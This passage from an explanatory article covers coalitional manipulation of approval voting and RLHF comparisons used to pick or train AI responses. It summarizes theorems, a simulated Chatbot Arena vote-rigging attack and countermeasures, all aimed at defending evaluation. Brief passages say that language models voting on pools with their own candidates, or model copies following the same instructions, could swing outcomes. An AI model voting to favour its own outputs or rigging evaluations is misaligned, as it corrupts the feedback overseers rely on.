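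*Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) reports simulations in which artificial voters, trained by reinforcement learning, learned to manipulate when they had complete information. Under uncertainty, they settled on simple cutoff strategies, which were stable and fair but often worse for the group as a whole.

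### Free-riding in groups

The thresholds of Sinay and Gonen apply to one rater who changes her ballot while the others keep theirs, so they don't show how many ballots a coalition would have to know. Raters who plan together can tell one another how they will vote, and under PAV they may be able to manipulate the result even when none of them could alone.

Suppose again that 100 raters choose five responses:

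| Raters | Truly approve | Ballots under the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | a | a |
| 20 | a, b | b |
| 15 | c | c |
| 15 | d | d |
| 15 | e | e |
| 15 | f | f |

With honest ballots, PAV selects {a, c, d, e, f}. The 20 raters who approve both a and b already have a, so b would add only 20 × 1/2 = 10, while each of the other responses adds 15. If one of the 20 drops a, b's contribution rises to 10.5 and the committee stays the same. If all 20 drop a, b's contribution rises to 20, and the committee becomes {a, b, c, d, e}. Each of the 20 then gets two approved responses instead of one, and the 15 supporters of f lose the only response they approve.

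The coalition's members risk nothing by making the deal if they know that the first 20 raters will mark only a. Those 20 ballots guarantee a place for a, and the coalition's own 20 ballots guarantee one for b, whatever the other 60 raters do. The members all approve the same two responses, so under a strategyproof rule they could not have gained by lying together.

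## Could real raters of model responses carry out such manipulation?

The theorems show only that some lists of ballots give a coalition an opportunity to gain by lying. To use that opportunity, the coalition's members must care which responses win, know enough about the other ballots, work out what to mark, and trust one another to vote as planned.

### Who cares which responses win?

Many raters have little stake in the outcome. Annotators paid per task have a reason to work quickly and may never learn which responses the company selected, so careless ballots are a more likely problem than dishonest ones. If their pay depends on agreeing with one another, they have a reason to coordinate, but not to favour any particular response.

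An annotator who doesn't care about the result is also cheap to recruit, because a false ballot costs her nothing.

Some people care about the outcome. Participants who contribute opinions to a public slate want it to include their own views. Developers want their models to rank high on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, because a high rank is good publicity.

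Language models may also have a stake in the outcome, depending on their training and instructions. In *HybridQuestion*, six models voted on a pool that included their own candidates. In the next round, 70 of the 100 voters were AI agents. If all 70 had approved the same 30 candidates and no others, those 30 would have won regardless of how the humans voted.

### How much must a coalition know?

Under AV, a coalition of more than half the raters can impose any committee without knowing anything about the other ballots. The four vote traders among the seven raters formed such a coalition.

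A smaller coalition takes a risk. Suppose only two of the seven raters make a deal. Rater 1 approves w1, x and y, and rater 2 approves w2, x and y. Two responses win, and ties go to the earlier response in the order w1, w2, x, y, z1, z2. The table shows two possibilities for the other five ballots.

| Approvals from the other five raters | Honest result | Result if both mark only x and y |
| --- | --- | --- |
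| w1 and w2 get 3 each, x and y get 2 each, z1 and z2 get none | w1, w2 | x, y |
| w1 and w2 get 3 each, x and y get 1 each, z1 and z2 get 4 each | w1, w2 | z1, z2 |

The deal gets each of them two approved responses instead of one in the first case, but in the second each loses the only one she had. They need to know roughly how the others will vote before they can tell whether the deal would help them.

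Half the raters is also an important threshold in the work of Arribillaga and colleagues on obvious group manipulations, although they study rankings with a single winner. They assume that the members of a coalition know one another's preferences and which results each joint ballot leaves possible, but not how anyone else will vote. A lie is obvious if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- Honest ballots could lead to a result that every member likes less than anything that could follow the lie.
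- The lie could lead to a result that every member likes more than anything that could follow honest ballots.

If there are at least three raters and at least three responses, any rule that always elects a response ranked first by more than half the raters gives some coalition an obvious manipulation, except possibly when there are exactly four raters and three responses. In that case, no coalition has an obvious manipulation under Borda's rule. Under rules that always elect such a majority favorite, coalitions of fewer than half the raters never have an obvious manipulation, and with an odd number of raters, the smallest coalition that has one is a bare majority.

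Rules that use only raters' first choices can protect against larger coalitions. For example, one designated rater could decide the winner unless all the others agree on a different response. With n raters, no coalition of n − 2 or fewer has an obvious manipulation under this rule. Among rules that use only first choices, only a dictatorship can protect against coalitions of every size.

An obvious manipulation can still backfire. In the earlier example with 100 raters, the 50 who rank c last all vote for b, although 25 of them prefer a. Suppose 49 of the other raters vote for a and one votes for b. If everyone voted honestly, a would win with 74 votes. Because the coalition votes dishonestly, b wins with 51, which is a worse result for the 25 members who prefer a.

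### Is the lie hard to compute?

Under AV, a coalition that wants a particular committee can do no better than have every member approve exactly the responses in it. Those responses then get as many approvals as the coalition can provide, and other responses get none from the coalition. The hard part is finding a committee that can win and that every member prefers to the result of honest voting.

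*Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Yang, 2023) proves that such manipulation can be difficult when there are many responses. The proof uses elections like this one, in which ten raters choose three responses. Six of them each approve a different pair from a, b, c and d, and the other four all approve w1, w2 and w3. With honest ballots, w1, w2 and w3 win with four approvals each, while a, b, c and d have three each, so the six raters get nothing they approve. If the six all mark a, b and c instead, those three win, and each of the six gets at least one response they approve, because every pair includes a, b or c.

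Now suppose there are only two places, and the four other raters approve just w1 and w2. The six can no longer all gain. If they elect a and b, for example, the rater who approves c and d still gets nothing.

With more responses and raters, the coalition has to find k responses that include at least one from every member's pair. This is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Yang's result holds even if only four raters are outside the coalition.

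The proof requires every member of a given coalition to gain. In the example with two places, the other five members can leave out the rater who approves c and d. If all five approve a and b, those responses win by five approvals to four.

The problem is also easy when there are few responses. The blue-sky example has 15 possible committees, and choosing four responses out of 20 gives 4,845, so a computer can check them all. Yang shows that a small coalition of fixed size can quickly find a successful lie, if one exists, even when there are many responses. A coalition of three can sort the responses into at most eight groups, by which members approve each one. All responses in a group are equally good for every member, so the coalition should pick those with the most support from other raters. There are at most 792 ways to divide five places among the groups.

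Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2018) study a related rule in *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections*. Each rater marks a fixed number of options, and those with the most marks win. In their example, seven jurors choose two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony and mark two each. Three juniors like a video-game piece and a film score. Two seniors like two pieces by Mozart, and two other seniors like two by Beethoven. If everyone is honest, the juniors' pieces win with three marks each, against two for each of the others. The four seniors instead agree to mark the same piece by Mozart and the same piece by Beethoven, which win with four marks each.

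Any of four such pairs would suit the seniors equally well. In larger elections, there may be far too many good targets to check one by one. Bredereck and colleagues therefore let each member assign a value to every option, and they ask how hard it is to find the best joint ballots:

- If the coalition wants the highest total value for its members, a fast method exists. It tries each possible score for the weakest winner, then works out which options are most worth the marks needed to reach that score.
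- If the coalition wants its worst-off member to do as well as possible, the problem is NP-hard.

Computing a lie for a single rater is often easy. Meir, Procaccia and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* for AV with raters who value some responses more than others. Cumulative voting, in which each rater divides a fixed number of points among the responses, is an exception. When there are many points, choosing which responses to push into the winning set is NP-hard. The problem is easy again if the rater only wants as many acceptable responses as possible in the winning set. It is also easy for a coalition whose members agree on which responses are acceptable, because they can pool their points.

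According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, finding a profitable lie under PAV is computationally hard in general, even for one rater. But finding the winner from honest ballots is also hard in general. If the product team can compute the winner, a manipulator with the same software can test false ballots. A free-rider who approves five responses has only 31 ways to leave some or all of them off her ballot.

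All these results assume that the manipulators know the other ballots. With only a few raters and responses, that knowledge is likely to be harder to get than the computing power needed to find a manipulation.

### Can the members trust one another?

Under approval voting, members of a coalition can break their promises without losing any approved responses, so the other members have to rely on their goodwill or on a reward. Bredereck and colleagues assume that a coalition stays together and do not study how it forms or whether it is stable.

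In one of the paper's examples, two members each have one vote, and two options win. By changing their votes, the members can raise their combined value from 7 to 11, but the second member's value falls from 7 to 1 while the first's rises from 0 to 10. The second member has no reason to go along unless the first pays her at least 6. A payment of 6 would leave the first with a gain of 4.

Trust isn't an issue when one person controls several accounts. It may not be an issue for copies of one language model either, because if they all follow the same instructions, they may cast similar ballots without exchanging messages.

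### Trading favours across prompts

In the voting model, each selection is a separate election in which every rater has read every response. In annotation projects, raters often judge many prompts but see only a few responses to each. Seeing fewer responses makes some deals harder to carry out. If each rater sees four of 20 responses at random, she has a one-in-five chance of seeing a particular response that she has promised not to approve.

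Under AV, no coalition can make all its members better off when there is a single prompt with one place, but a coalition can do so across two such prompts. Suppose seven raters judge responses w1 and x for the first prompt and w2 and y for the second.

| Raters | Approve for the first prompt | Approve for the second prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | w1, x | y |
| 3, 4 | x | w2, y |
| 5, 6, 7 | w1 | w2 |

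With honest ballots, w1 and w2 each win by five approvals to four. If raters 1 and 2 stop approving w1, x wins the first prompt, and if raters 3 and 4 stop approving w2 in return, y wins the second. Each of the four raters then gets a response they approve of for both prompts instead of one.

These are the same approvals as in the earlier vote trade with two places, but spread over two prompts. A rule that protects against coalitions on each prompt may therefore fail to protect the project as a whole. With thousands of prompts, raters have many more chances to trade votes.

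### Lying in comparisons that train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce the kinds of output that raters prefer in comparisons, so raters influence what the model later writes, though they don't choose a set of responses. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single rater can manipulate two existing methods designed for raters with different preferences.

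In their example, outputs have two features. Rater 1 cares only about the first and rater 2 only about the second. Output a has 1/2 of each feature, and output b has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. The method chooses the output with the higher total value.

| Output | True value for rater 1 | Value for rater 2 | Honest total | Value rater 1 reports when lying | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
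| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If the raters give honest comparisons, the method chooses a. Rater 1 can instead answer as if she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first. The method then chooses b, which raises her value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's from 1/2 to 0.

The loss to the group can be much greater. Suppose an output is slightly useful to one rater, worthless to everyone else, and full of a feature that nobody cares about. If that rater pretends to care strongly about the feature, the method may choose this output over one that is very valuable to all the other raters.

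These theoretical examples assume that the method learns each rater's reported preferences perfectly. They are not evidence that real raters behave this way.

Preventing such lies completely can greatly reduce the total value to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with n raters achieves at most 1/n of the best possible total value. Suppose the method always chooses the favourite output of one particular rater out of ten. That output is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while another output is worth almost 1 to all ten. The method then achieves a total of about 1, when about 10 was possible.

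They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate, with a margin of error, how much weight she gives each feature. It then takes the median weight for each feature and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights within those margins.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration, as it did for raters who chose a response's length. If the median weight on humour is negative, a rater who wants more humour can't make it positive by claiming to want even more.

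The method relies on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. Under that assumption, a rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The limit also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the model might learn to do. If coverage stays the same, making four times as many comparisons halves the limit.

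The method may also fall short of the best total value. The bound on this shortfall has two parts, roughly proportional to

√(d/n) and n · √(d/N).

The first part shrinks as the number of raters grows, but the second increases unless each rater also makes more comparisons. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, which is eight times as many comparisons in total.

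The guarantee covers only a rater who lies alone. With perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature, so groups can manipulate it. Suppose three raters each want much more of one feature, a different one for each rater, and slightly less of the other two. If they compare responses honestly, the method reduces all three features. But they all gain if they pretend to want more of every feature, just as Peleg and Sudhölter's three voters gained by voting yes on every proposal.

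### Rigging a leaderboard in simulation

Chatbot Arena ranks models using users' votes on pairs of answers. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily dishonest votes could change the ranking. To avoid corrupting the real site, they ran a simulation that added false votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They treated 90% of the past votes as already cast and the remaining 10% as cast by other users during the attack.

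In the simplest attack, someone tries to recognise a particular model's answers and always votes for them. This is inefficient because the site had more than 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. Moving the model up one place could take more than 10,000 votes, including votes on comparisons between other models.

Min and colleagues found a much more efficient approach, in which the attacker uses every comparison, including those between two other models. Those votes can also affect the target's rank because the site calculates all scores together from the full set of votes. An attacker could improve a model's rank this way with only hundreds of false votes, less than 0.1% of the number already in the data. In one test, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved a small Microsoft model up by one place, while this kind of rigging moved it up by 15.

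These figures come from real votes and the site's scoring method, so they are stronger evidence of a practical risk than a proof that some successful lie exists. But they don't measure how often people rig votes on the live site. They also concern pairwise comparisons of whole models, so we can't infer from them how many false approval ballots would change a committee.

### Which countermeasures stop which step?

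*Random assignment* makes coalition members less likely to work on the same prompt. Suppose ten of 1,000 raters are colluding, and each prompt goes to seven raters at random. Two or more colluders will share fewer than one prompt in 500, and four or more will share about one in six million. But if 300 of the 1,000 are colluding, at least four will share about one prompt in eight.

Colluders can also agree in advance to favour a certain kind of response wherever they see it. One rater may then be enough to change the result on any prompt where the margin is a single approval.

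*Hidden tallies* make it harder for a small coalition to know whether a lie will help or backfire. They don't stop a majority, which can impose its choice without knowing the other ballots. Members may also be able to guess the votes by reading the responses, especially when the task has a correct answer. Hiding the individual votes would not be enough on Chatbot Arena, because Min and colleagues designed a version of their attack that uses only the published scores.

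Secret ballots make it harder for coalition members to trust one another. If the product team publishes only the winning responses, members can't directly check who kept the agreement, so paying for a vote is risky. Secrecy does not deter someone who controls all the ballots herself.

Keeping raters from communicating may prevent them from forming an agreement. It doesn't work against one person with several accounts or copies of a model that follow the same instructions. In these cases, the team needs to check identities and limit the number of ballots from each source. Min and colleagues note that daily voting limits could stop an attack that needs more than 10,000 votes. An attack that needs only hundreds is easier to spread over several days or accounts.

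*Audits* can discourage raters from casting false ballots by making it likely that someone will catch them. If the team rechecks a random 10% of ballots and can recognise every false one, a coalition that casts 20 false ballots has about a 12% chance of escaping detection.

A false ballot is easiest to recognise when the response is clearly right or wrong. In the vote trade, rater 1 leaves out a response she likes, but a rater with a higher standard might leave it out too. The team could show her the response again in another batch and see whether her judgment changes. Identical ballots are weaker evidence, since honest raters with similar tastes also produce them.

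*Limits on ballot size* do little to stop coalitions. When k responses win, a coalition can support its target set by marking only the k responses in it, so a cap of k does not restrict the coalition. The four seniors on the music jury succeeded even though each juror could mark only two pieces. A lower cap can make coordination harder, but it may also force honest raters to omit some responses they approve of.
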